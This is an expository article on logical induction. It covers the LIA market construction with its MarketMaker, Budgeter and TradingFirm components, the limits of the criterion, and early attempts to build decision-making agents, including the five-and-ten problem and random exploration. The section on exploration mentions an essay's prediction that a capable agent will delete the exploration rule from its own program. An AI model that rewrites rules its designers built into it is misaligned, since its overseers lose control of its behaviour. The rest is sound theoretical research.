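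On day 5 the allowance is 1/32 of a dollar, or about 3.1 cents. Suppose MarketMaker faces the trader that demands 1 − 2p² shares, and tries fractions with small denominators first. It rejects 2/3 because the trader would gain 3.7 cents if the sentence is true. The first fraction to pass is 5/7, where the trader sells about 0.02 shares and gains at most 1.5 cents. The search always ends because the trader's possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so it stays below the allowance throughout some small region around the fixed point, and every such region contains fractions.

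The daily allowances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to no more than $1. So if MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain stays below $1 in every world, though its losses can be any size. The trader therefore does not exploit the market.

Defensive forecasting is a forerunner of this step. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) credits this game-theoretic prediction strategy to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer.

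MarketMaker never uses the deductive process. Its guarantee covers every assignment of true and false, even one in which φ and not-φ are both true, so the prices can come to reflect logic only through the traders and the way the algorithm limits the traders' losses.

### Budgeter: a limit on each trader's losses

The algorithm has to stop losing traders before their losses can hide other traders' gains, so it cannot simply add up the traders' orders and give the total to MarketMaker. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, their combined gain is zero, and MarketMaker's condition holds even though the first trader exploits the market.

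Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world, it calculates the money the trader has left, which is b plus the trader's gains or losses so far in that world. It then multiplies the day's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left).

Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader is already down $3 in one plausible world, so it has $2 left there. If today's order would lose $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. If the trader is $1 ahead in another world, it has $6 left there, so a possible loss of $3 in that world doesn't require a further reduction. The halved order leaves the trader with nothing in the first world, so Budgeter cancels all its later orders, even if the deductive process eventually rules out that world.

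Budgeter prevents a trader from losing more than its budget in any plausible world, and it does not change a trader that never comes close to losing that much. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter does not change it and it still exploits the market.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the algorithm more compactly, cancelling outright any order a trader can't afford, and say their changes make no difference. But whether a trader can afford an order depends on the day's price, so the order can drop suddenly to zero as the price changes. Suppose one trader has $1 and always orders two shares, while a second, with enough money to cover any loss, always sells 1.25 shares. Up to 50 cents, the first order stands and the two traders together buy 0.75 shares. Above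 50 cents, the first order is cancelled and they sell 1.25. No price brings the total to zero, and at any price the two together could gain at least 37.5 cents. If the first order instead shrinks gradually, as it does under Budgeter, the first trader buys 1/p shares once the price, p dollars, exceeds 50 cents, and the two orders balance at 80 cents.

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" also enter the algorithm through Budgeter, because it checks losses only in plausible worlds. *Market Logic I* objects that the construction assumes classical logic and classical probability, so it gives no independent support for either. According to the same essay, Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add to $1.

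Sudhir and Tran-Thanh raise a related objection, that the framework ignores the structure of sentences with "for all" and "there is". A plausible world treats "7 has property P" and "some number has property P" as unrelated until the deductive process lists the implication from the first to the second. Worlds that violate the implication then stop being plausible, so this is only partly a defect. But no finite sentence can express the converse, that if some number has the property then one of 0, 1, 2 and so on has it. The converse is essentially Gaifman's condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues gave up to keep the reasoner computable.

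### TradingFirm: all efficient traders in one

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs each program it considers for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows. A program paired with n² gets 100 steps on day 10 and 10,000 on day 100. If the program outputs a valid order within that limit, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader orders nothing that day. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in the list, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough steps to finish.

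The firm adds one trader a day, so trader k starts on day k. Starting late changes a trader's total by a fixed amount, which is whatever it would have gained or lost in the first k − 1 days. A trader that exploits the market therefore still does so.

Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk, so the firm runs a copy of each trader at every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The first trader's $1 copy, for example, has weight 1/4, and the third trader's $5 copy has weight 1/256.

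This gives infinitely many copies each day, but a program can still compute the total of their orders. By day n each trader has placed finitely many orders, so the program can calculate an upper bound on that trader's losses. All the trader's copies with budgets above this bound place identical orders, so the program adds their weights together and treats them as one copy.

The weights also limit the firm's losses. The copies of trader k can lose at most 2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) dollars in total. The series in brackets sums to 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in a plausible world.

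Now suppose the third trader exploits the market and its losses always stay below $5. Its $5 copy places the same orders, and the firm holds 1/256 of them. When the trader is $1 million ahead in some plausible world, the firm's share is worth about $3,906, and the rest of the firm has lost at most $2. The trader's possible gains grow without limit, so the firm's do too. The same calculation applies to any trader on the list, so if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm also exploits it.

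### Why no trader exploits the result

Each day, TradingFirm reads the prices of all earlier days and outputs one large order formula. MarketMaker turns that formula into the day's prices, and TradingFirm reads these the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues write the complete algorithm, which they call LIA, in a single line:

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

If an efficient trader exploited these prices, the firm would too, and its possible gains would have no limit. But MarketMaker keeps those gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices, and LIA is a logical inductor.

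The same two facts limit how much each trader can gain. If the third trader never risks as much as $5, then 1/256 of its gain, minus $2, must stay below $1, so its gain from the day it joins must be less than $768. But the limit doubles with each place down the list and each extra dollar of budget, so for the hundredth trader with the same $5 budget, it is about 10³² dollars.

On any day, a sentence that does not appear in the firm's order has a price of zero, even if it is "1 + 1 = 2".

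### A market with one sentence and two traders

A small example shows how a market of this kind combines opinions. At price p, trader A demands 3·(0.8 − p) shares of a sentence φ, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader B demands 0.2 − p shares. Their orders add up to 2.6 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.65, where A buys 0.45 shares and B sells 0.45. This price is a weighted average of 80 and 20 cents, with three times as much weight on A's opinion as on B's.

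If φ proves true, A gains 0.45 × $0.35, or about 16 cents, and B loses the same amount. If φ proves false, A loses about 29 cents to B. Suppose the multipliers 3 and 1 are the traders' wealth in dollars. After φ proves true, A has $3.16 and B has $0.84. If they value the next sentence as they valued φ, its price is 67.4 cents. If φ proves false instead, the next price is 60.6 cents. In both cases the price moves towards the valuation of the trader that was right, although neither trader has changed its valuation.

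With a different rule for the size of the bets, this shift in wealth matches Bayes' theorem exactly. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed traders who each stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate, a strategy known as Kelly betting. Compared with the orders above, a Kelly bettor's order is larger by a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 4.4 at 65 cents. The factor is the same for both traders, so the price is still 65 cents, but more money changes hands:

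| | Before | After φ proves true | After φ proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of all wealth | 75% | 92.3% | 42.9% |
| B's share of all wealth | 25% | 7.7% | 57.1% |
| Price of the next sentence | 65.0¢ | 75.4¢ | 45.7¢ |

A Bayesian would get the same numbers by treating A and B as hypotheses with prior probabilities of 75% and 25%. Hypothesis A gives φ a probability of 80% and hypothesis B gives it 20%, so φ has a probability of 65% overall. Once φ proves true, the probability of A becomes 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.65, or about 92.3%.

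Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen estimates of how often an event occurs. The market price closely followed the observed frequency. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 trials, the bettors with estimates near two thirds were the richest, and the distribution of wealth closely matched what a Bayesian would believe after the same trials.

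They also proved a bound on the market's regret, which is how much worse it does than its best trader. They scored each forecast by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened, and added up the scores. The market's total exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For trader B, who starts with a quarter of the wealth, the bound is 1.39, however many sentences the market prices and whichever of them turn out true. The result requires every trader to use Kelly betting.

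LIA also gives more influence to traders that have done well, but it does not follow Bayes' theorem exactly. The weights in TradingFirm never change. A successful trader gains influence because its past gains increase how much Budgeter lets it risk. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 that has gained $9 in every plausible world can risk $10. If a trader is ahead in some plausible worlds but behind in others, Budgeter limits it according to the worlds in which it is behind, so a bet on an open question brings no extra influence until the deductive process settles the question.

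Each of LIA's traders can correct one kind of inconsistency and ignore everything else, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every observation. For example, a trader can profit from a price gap between φ and not-not-φ without estimating whether φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from earlier methods of combining experts.

### Any logical inductor can be represented as a market

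In LIA, only MarketMaker takes the opposite side of the firm's trades. *Market Logic I* describes a market in which the orders balance. One trader has 70 cents to invest in a share, and another has 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, the first buys one share and the second sells one. The seller sets aside the 70 cents it receives and its own 30 cents, which together cover the largest possible payout, so the market maker carries no risk.

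A later argument shows that any logical inductor's prices can come from a balanced market of this kind, whatever program produced them. It takes the given prices and one trader, T, with a fixed budget, and adds a second trader, M, that always places the opposite order. The two orders cancel, so the market clears at the given prices.

So far this would work for any prices, however bad. Bad prices are ruled out by requiring that M also have a finite budget. M loses whatever T gains, so if T exploits the prices, for example by buying "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, M eventually runs out of money. But if T does not exploit the prices, its gains with a fixed budget have an upper limit, so M can start with more money than that and trade forever.

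To extend the argument to all efficient traders, let M take the opposite side of their combined orders. The argument requires the traders' budgets to have a finite total, which limits their combined losses, but it also requires a limit on their combined gains. Even if each trader's gains are limited, the limits could grow so fast along the list that their weighted sum is infinite, so the weights must shrink fast enough to compensate. Dividing each trader's weight by the limit on its gains always gives suitable weights, but there may be no way to compute them.

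With this condition, every logical inductor corresponds to a market that contains all efficient traders and one additional trader, M, that balances them. The argument shows that the given prices clear this market, but other prices may clear it too, because M cancels the other traders' orders at any price it can afford. A program can be a logical inductor without simulating the market, so logical inductors much faster than LIA may exist.

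### Computable but not usable

LIA is computable, meaning that given any day number n, it halts and outputs the exact prices for that day. By contrast, no program can compute the predictions of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations by its simplicity.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give LIA's running time. They call it underspecified, because it depends on the sequence in which the program lists the traders and tries the fractions. (The sequence of traders also affects the choices of an agent that relies on such a market.) Even if MarketMaker had to price only 100 sentences and tried only whole-cent prices, it would have roughly 10²⁰⁰ price lists to choose from. Testing one list could require checking up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false. As the days pass, the firm's order includes more traders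 and sentences, and the shrinking allowance requires increasingly precise prices.

A faster program could not remove all of these limits, because no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors in general face a trade-off between the time needed to compute a day's prices and the number of days the prices take to approach their final values. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

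Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for every theorem approaches $1, and that its price for any other sentence approaches some lower value. But there is no computable bound on the number of days a theorem's price takes to settle near $1. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any price level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price is lower than the program allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price converges to some value below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can give these days.

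A user also cannot make LIA concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. LIA processes its traders in the order of the list, regardless of which sentences they trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and call LIA's running time "abysmal". They compare LIA to Solomonoff's theory, which is also unusable in practice. Its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nevertheless now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that LIA's way of combining traders will likewise lead to practical algorithms eventually.

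## What the criterion does not promise at any finite time

For every efficient trader whose possible losses are bounded, the criterion guarantees that there is some amount G that the trader's net worth never exceeds, on any day or in any plausible world. It does not specify G, which differs from trader to trader. A stronger criterion would guarantee a single G for all such traders.

No logical inductor can meet the stronger guarantee, even if we count only traders that never risk more than $1. Suppose the language includes the sentences "coin 1 lands heads", "coin 2 lands heads" and so on, and the axioms have no bearing on them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each of a logical inductor's prices approaches a limit, and that these limits obey the laws of probability. Ten coins can land in 1,024 different sequences, whose limiting prices add up to $1, so at least one sequence has a limiting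 price of less than a tenth of a cent. From some day on, that sequence costs less than a fifth of a cent. A trader programmed to buy 500 shares of it on such a day pays less than $1. The trader is more than $499 ahead in the worlds where the coins land that way, and those worlds stay plausible forever. With twenty coins, a similar trader can be almost $500,000 ahead at the same risk.

For LIA, we can at least calculate a limit for each trader. The reasoning that gave $768 for the third trader with a $5 budget gives 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars for trader k with a budget of b dollars. If the list orders programs by length, a 50-bit program comes roughly 10¹⁵th, and its limit has more than 300 trillion digits. With weights that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2⁻ᵏ, the limit for the same program with a $1 budget falls to about 10³¹ dollars. But the weights must have a finite total, so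 they have to shrink towards zero along the list, and the limits still grow without bound.

Even a small limit on a trader's gains doesn't determine when the reasoner will stop making mistakes. If a trader earns 20 cents each time the reasoner makes a particular mistake, and its total gains stay below $768, the reasoner makes that mistake fewer than 3,840 times. It could make them all in the first eleven years or spread them over a billion years.

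### Changing the prices on finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. In their example, someone ruins a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero. That day, a trader can get a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and make $1 million. But the opportunity lasts one day and the gain is finite, so the market is still a logical inductor.

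For the proof, suppose that a trader exploits the original market. It might trade differently in the ruined one, because its orders can depend on past prices. For example, a trader that buys p₂₃(φ) shares of φ every day buys 0.6 shares a day if φ cost 60 cents on day 23, but none if that price is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore construct a copy of the trader that ignores the ruined prices. Wherever the trader's formula refers to a price from the first 23 days, the copy uses the original price, which is stored in its program. (In LIA, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so a finite table is enough.) From day 24 on, the copy places the same orders as the original trader at the same prices, so their totals can differ only by a fixed amount, which they gained or lost in the first 23 days. The copy's losses are still bounded and its possible gains still unlimited,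 so it exploits the ruined market. The same argument works in the other direction.

A logical inductor can therefore hold absurd beliefs for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it can break Cromwell's rule, which says not to give a statement a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. For example, it might temporarily assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. They also had to allow for such errors when they defined conditional probability. The probability of φ given ψ is normally the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If the market's prices do not yet reflect how "and" works for these sentences, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents and ψ 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Their definition therefore caps the result at 100%.

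The theorem implies that no finite record of prices can show whether a system meets the criterion. Suppose an auditor has recorded every price that a system set over a million days. However good or bad the record is, the system meets the criterion if it sets the same prices as LIA from then on, and fails if it prices every sentence at 50 cents from then on. If the system stops after a million days, the criterion doesn't apply to it, because the definition requires prices for every day.

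A developer could instead prove that a system's program meets the criterion, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for LIA. But no procedure can decide whether every program meets it. Suppose a program copies LIA's prices while running another program, M, for one more step each day. If M ever halts, the copying program prices every sentence at 50 cents from that day on. The copying program is a logical inductor exactly when M runs forever, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program is a logical inductor could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible.

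An auditor can still measure how much money a particular set of traders would have made from the recorded prices, but the criterion sets no threshold above which that profit is too large.

### Limited losses instead of immunity

Abram Demski has argued that a bounded reasoner should expect limited losses to each bookie rather than complete immunity. Demski starts from the condition that the bookie in a Dutch book argument must know no more than the agent. If a bookie wins because of inside information about a horse race, the other bettors are not irrational. But it is unclear what counts as inside information for a reasoner with limited computing power.

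Demski gives the example of an agent that knows the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle are 119 and 120 centimetres long, and sells tickets for 50 cents that pay $1 if the longest side is 169 centimetres. One bookie buys a ticket after applying Pythagoras' theorem, and another buys one after measuring the side. The agent loses 50 cents to each. In the classical argument, only the first bookie has made a Dutch book, because the second used information the agent didn't have. Demski proposes to drop this distinction and let the reasoner learn to avoid logical mistakes the way it learns that the sun rises every morning. It may lose money to a bookie before it learns, but only a limited amount.

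Demski agreed with a critic who objected that ordinary probabilities already allow this, since an agent that keeps losing to the same bookie can infer that the bookie knows more and stop betting. An agent can also refuse some bookies from the start, but only because it already knows what they would teach it. The classical theory assumes that the agent knows the laws of probability in advance, and Demski accepts this assumption for an agent with enough computing power to apply them.

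This is a good reason not to demand immunity, but it leaves open how much the agent may lose to one bookie or to all of them together. Suppose a new bookie arrives every day, knows one remote digit of π, and wins 90 cents by betting on it at the agent's price of 10 cents. The agent can lose 90 cents a day forever and still meet the criterion, because no single bookie gains more than that. But if some efficient method produces all the bookies' bets, the criterion limits the total gain of a trader that uses the method.

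The criterion lacks a common bound because it covers infinitely many traders. Demski may be right that logical and empirical mistakes do not differ in principle, but the comparison with learning from experience does not explain the missing bound, because that kind of learning can come with explicit bounds. In the market of Kelly bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed, the bound on regret is about 13.8 if a million traders start with equal wealth, whether the sentences are about rain or about π. But the bound grows as a trader's initial share of the wealth shrinks. In an infinite list, some traders must start with arbitrarily small shares, so no single number covers them all.

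### Prices that never change

The criterion also rejects some prices that appear to have no faults. Suppose we replace each of a logical inductor's prices with the limit it approaches, and then hold these prices constant forever. They obey the laws of probability and put every theorem at exactly $1, and no undecided sentence has a price of $0 or $1. A trader can exploit them anyway. (No program can compute all these limits, so they do not strictly form a market, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of price lists.)

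The proof uses the coin sentences again. The trader works through all possible sequences of heads and tails, from the shortest to the longest: H, T, HH, HT, TH, TT, HHH and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before. Prices never change, so it gets back exactly what it paid. It then buys shares in the next sequence. If that sequence has m coins and costs p dollars, the trader buys

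2ᵐ / max(1, 2ᵐ · p)

shares, which never cost more than $1 in total. The formula is continuous and uses only the permitted operations.

If the constant prices treat the coins as fair and independent, each sequence of m coins costs 1/2ᵐ dollars. In the world where every coin lands heads, the trader's net worth changes as follows:

| Day | Sequence | Price | Shares | Net worth if every coin lands heads |
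|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 50¢ | 2 | +$1 |
| 2 | T | 50¢ | 2 | −$1 |
| 3 | HH | 25¢ | 4 | +$3 |
| 4 | HT | 25¢ | 4 | −$1 |
| 5 | TH | 25¢ | 4 | −$1 |
| 6 | TT | 25¢ | 4 | −$1 |
| 7 | HHH | 12.5¢ | 8 | +$7 |

Other coherent prices can be exploited too. The prices of the 2ᵐ sequences of m coins must add up to $1, so at least one sequence has a price of 1/2ᵐ dollars or less. When the trader reaches that sequence, it buys 2ᵐ shares for at most $1, so it is at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars ahead in worlds where the sequence is correct. With ten coins that is $1,023, and with twenty it is more than $1 million. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1 in any world, but its highest plausible net worth grows without limit, so it exploits the prices.

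The large gains can all occur in the same world. If we start with the cheaper of H and T and keep adding whichever next outcome gives the cheaper sequence, the price falls by at least half at every step. In the world where the coins land in this sequence, the trader's net worth reaches ever higher peaks, although it can be −$1 on most days in between.

The proof can use undecidable sentences of arithmetic instead of coins, but they must be chosen carefully. Statements that stronger and stronger theories are consistent do not work, for example, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so is a weaker one, which rules out some combinations of true and false.

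A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices keep moving. The trader loses money whenever it sells a sequence for less than it paid, and these losses can accumulate without limit. The criterion therefore restricts how prices approach their limits as well as the limits themselves. A market can satisfy the criterion despite a million days of absurd prices, but not if it fixes its prices at the limits that a logical inductor approaches.

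One response is to narrow the definition of exploitation. A trader might count as exploiting the market only if its gains are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The trader above makes its unlimited gains in worlds that are each so improbable that it seems reasonable to ignore them. The definition could also require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity, not just reach higher and higher peaks.

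The second suggestion probably does not save constant prices. With fair coins, a trader can buy one share of H for 50 cents, one of HH for 25 cents, one of HHH for 12.5 cents and so on, and keep them all. It never spends more than $1 in total, but if every coin lands heads, each share is worth $1, so its net worth grows without bound. For other constant prices, the trader has to use the prices to find a sequence whose prices fall quickly enough. A sketch of a general proof exists, but it omits the details of making these choices continuous.

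Another response is to require a reasoner to meet the criterion for every deductive process. The reasoner is then a rule that sets prices based on what the process has listed so far. Constant prices fail this requirement because if one process lists "coin 1 lands heads" and another lists its negation, the price of that sentence must approach $1 in the first case and $0 in the second. Constant prices can only work for a process whose results the designer already knows, so they involve no learning.

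In unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, a weaker criterion allows constant prices for a single deductive process. But any rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process apparently also meets the original one, so the choice between them would matter little if we required either for every process. The public description of this result was written from memory, with a caveat that the theorem may need further technical assumptions. Requiring the criterion for every process also does not make it testable, because changing a rule's prices on finitely many days still does not affect whether the rule passes.

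### Too strong to approximate

The objections so far concern what the criterion allows at finite times. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez objects that it also demands too much, because having to guard against every efficient trader makes the criterion very hard to approximate. The objection appears in *Two Paths from Logical Induction: Part 0*, a September 2026 post in the *Agent Foundations* collection on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this research.

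The post's example is the nth binary digit of a number whose digits appear random, such as π. Vazquez Nuñez thinks an intelligent reasoner should give each digit a probability of one half until it has calculated that digit. But once n is large enough, a logical inductor must price the nth digit almost correctly by day n, because an efficient trader has time to calculate the digit and bet on it. The reasoner also gets more time each day and could calculate the digit itself, so this requirement is less absurd than it sounds.

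A more serious difficulty is that LIA's list of traders can't be approximated in the usual way, by replacing it with a simpler one and proving that the error is small. Leaving out even one trader with a tiny weight could let that trader exploit the market, because a tiny fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. Keeping every price within a cent of LIA's is not enough either. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 99 cents forever may be that close, but it fails the criterion because a trader can make a cent from it every day.

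A designer therefore cannot use the theory to work out how much computing a system needs to come within a given distance of the ideal. This limits its use for predicting how real systems behave. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists predictive models of bounded rationality among 29 research directions that could help reduce the risk of human extinction. Andrew Critch also co-wrote *Logical Induction*.

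Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested a more modest experiment in 2016. A designer could choose a limited subject, admit only traders that run in constant or linear time, and use a standard numerical method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They left open whether such a program would learn logical patterns well in practice.

Vazquez Nuñez tentatively suggests restricting the traders by simplicity, for example by the length of the shortest program that produces their trades. This would not solve the problem with π, because a short program can compute its digits, and only a tighter time limit would exclude a trader that uses such a program.

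But a fixed limit on program length would give a common bound on traders' gains. There are about 2.1 million programs of at most 20 bits. Suppose we give them all the same polynomial time limit, start them all on day 1, and have a version of TradingFirm weight them equally. The argument for LIA then shows that any of these traders that never risks as much as $1 gains less than about $12.6 million. This bound is large, but it applies to every such trader on every day.

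## First attempts to make decisions with a logical inductor (2017)

A logical inductor sets prices but does not act. The natural way to build an agent from one is to have the agent take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to those prices. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that such an agent can choose badly forever, even though no efficient trader exploits its prices.

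The agent needs an expected utility for each action it could take. Logical inductors can price quantities as well as sentences, and a share in a quantity between 0 and 1 pays that many dollars. If U is the agent's utility, then

E(U | ten) is the price of a share that pays U if the agent takes the ten and nothing otherwise, divided by the price of "the agent takes the ten".

If the first price is 8 cents and the second is 10 cents, the expected utility of taking the ten is 0.8.

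### The five-and-ten problem

Each day, the agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Its utility is the dollar amount it takes divided by ten, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. It takes the five if E(U | five) is greater than E(U | ten), and otherwise takes the ten.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads this agent to settle on the five. It works like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader uses conditional bets to keep the inductor's estimate of the five's value near 0.5, which is correct, and its estimate of the ten's value near zero, which is wrong.

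In a conditional bet on the ten, the buyer pays some price c, collects U if the agent takes the ten, and gets the money back if it takes the five. A trader can build this bet from ordinary shares by buying the share that pays U if the agent takes the ten and selling c shares of "the agent takes the ten". At a fair c, the sale raises exactly what the purchase costs. If the agent then takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader loses nothing.

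Suppose the rich trader has $999 and values the ticket at nothing, while a second trader has $1 and correctly values it at $1. If each orders tickets in proportion to its wealth and to the gap between its valuation and the price, the orders balance at a price of $0.001. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.001 and takes the five. Both traders get their money back, and the same thing happens the next day.

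If the agent took the ten once, the second trader would collect almost $1 on a ticket that cost a tenth of a cent, and its wealth would nearly double. After eleven such days the ticket would cost about 61 cents, and the agent would take the ten of its own accord. But the agent never takes the ten, so the second trader never gets paid.

The argument assumes that the deductive process lists each day's action and utility by the next day, so that the rich trader gets its money back in time to trade again. If the process is slower, the trader can use the same strategy on days that are further apart.

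### Bets that never settle

These prices satisfy the criterion because they are accurate for every bet that settles. The agent takes the five, and the five is worth 0.5. The price of "the agent takes the ten" approaches zero, and so does the price of the share that pays U in that case. Both limits are correct, but the agent's decision depends on the ratio of the two prices. The criterion does not constrain that ratio when both prices approach zero.

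Unexploitable beliefs therefore don't guarantee good choices, or even choices that nobody can exploit. Suppose each day the agent can keep a dollar or hand 10 cents of it to a stranger, and its utility is the amount it keeps. A rich trader can hold the conditional value of keeping the whole dollar near zero, so the agent hands over 10 cents every day. The stranger's gains grow without limit and at no risk, but they don't count as exploitation under the criterion because the stranger never trades at the agent's prices.

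A version of the difficulty arises even with unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that an agent certain of its own choice assigns every other action probability zero, so it cannot condition on those actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a divide-by-zero error and notes that the agent cannot escape it by learning or thinking more.

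Decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option before someone chooses one, have the same problem. Only the forecasts for the chosen option can be checked against events, as Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win.

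*FixDT*, an essay on agents whose beliefs influence the world, reports that researchers often call the trick the "futarchy hack", after a proposed form of government in which betting markets choose policies. It suggests that the best remedy may be a later criterion for choices that does not rely on the rewards of actions not taken.

### When the agent can prove what the ten is worth

Sam Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that ideas about provability can solve this particular example. The agent's utility is the value of the note it takes divided by ten, so there is a short proof that if the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1. Eisenstat's repair requires the inductor to give probability 1 to everything already proved and to assign probabilities that exactly follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

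An ordinary logical inductor only approaches these conditions. Suppose it prices the proved implication at 99.9% and "the agent takes the ten" at 0.1%. The 0.1% chance it leaves for the implication to be false can consist entirely of worlds in which the agent takes the ten and gets nothing, which makes E(U | ten) zero. The repaired inductor gives such worlds no probability, so E(U | ten) is exactly 1 as long as the price of "the agent takes the ten" is above zero, however rich the hostile trader is.

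However, Eisenstat regards the five-and-ten problem as only an illustration. The research was meant for problems in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to, at least with its computing power, and must generalise from experience. The repair does not help with these problems, because the agent has no experience of actions it never takes.

In an early design from Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, each trader receives an action to consider and predicts what would follow from it. But the design rewards traders only for predictions about the action the agent took, and Benson-Tilsen expects it to have the same trouble with false beliefs about the other actions.

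### Random exploration

Garrabrant considers a more general repair, in which the agent occasionally takes each action regardless of its expected utility. The agent takes the five if its price for "the agent takes the five" is below a small threshold ε, and takes the ten if its price for "the agent takes the ten" is below ε. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before.

This rule makes the agent unpredictable without a source of random numbers. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent usually takes the five. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" drops below a cent, the agent takes the ten, and anyone who bought that share collects $1. If traders learn to anticipate this, they push the price back above a cent, and the agent takes the five. The price settles near 1%, and the agent takes the ten on about one day in a hundred, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit.

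On those days the conditional bets on the ten settle, and the rich trader loses money. In the example with $999 and $1, the second trader needs eleven such days, which would take about 1,100 days to accumulate. From then on the agent takes the ten, apart from occasional exploration. Garrabrant guarantees only that the running share of days on which the agent takes the five keeps returning to about 1% or less, and it may rise above that in between.

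The agent has to take the action, not just consider it possible. A commenter suggested giving money to new traders who would keep the probability of each action above ε, so that the hostile trader would lose its wealth without the agent having to explore. Eisenstat replied that this would fail because conditional bets are void unless the agent takes the action.

The agent also cannot simply explore less and less on a fixed schedule. A discussion attached to *What would I do?*, the transcript of a 2020 talk by Garrabrant, gives a counterexample. Suppose the threshold on day n is 1/n. On days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, one trader holds the value of the ten near zero, and another holds the price of "the agent takes the ten" just above the threshold. Buying one share on each of these days costs just over 10 cents, 1 cent, 0.1 cents and so on, or about 11 cents in total. The second trader can therefore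 keep losing these bets forever without running out of money, and the agent never explores on those days. A more careful design works. Its exploration becomes ever rarer overall but still happens infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out.

The first problem with exploration is the damage a bad action can do. *Musings on Exploration* says that an agent should not launch a nuclear arsenal, fly downwards near the ground or overwrite its own program with random bits just to see what happens. The essay adds that Garrabrant's setting cannot represent such disasters, because each day has a separate utility and no mistake carries over to the next day.

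One reply is that the agent on day n can learn from its own earlier, simpler versions, so any one agent rarely has to explore. But the standard design still requires infinitely many explorations in total. The essay also predicts that a capable agent will delete the exploration rule from its own program. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an agent may keep the rule if it recognises that it could not otherwise reason about its alternatives.

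In the 2020 talk, Garrabrant agreed that exploration was "awful" but called it the best available way to deal with false beliefs about untaken actions.

### A reward for being predicted to take the five

The second cost is that the agent now has two reasons for taking an action, and the results may depend on the reason. Garrabrant demonstrates this by changing the utility to

U = A + 100 · P(A = 5)¹⁰⁰⁰,

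where A is the amount taken and P(A = 5) is the inductor's own price that day for "the agent takes the five". The exponent makes the second term large only if the inductor is almost certain that the agent will take the five. Suppose the agent explores once in a million days:

| Price of "takes the five" | Reward for the prediction | Utility of the five | Utility of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 99.9 | 104.9 | 109.9 |
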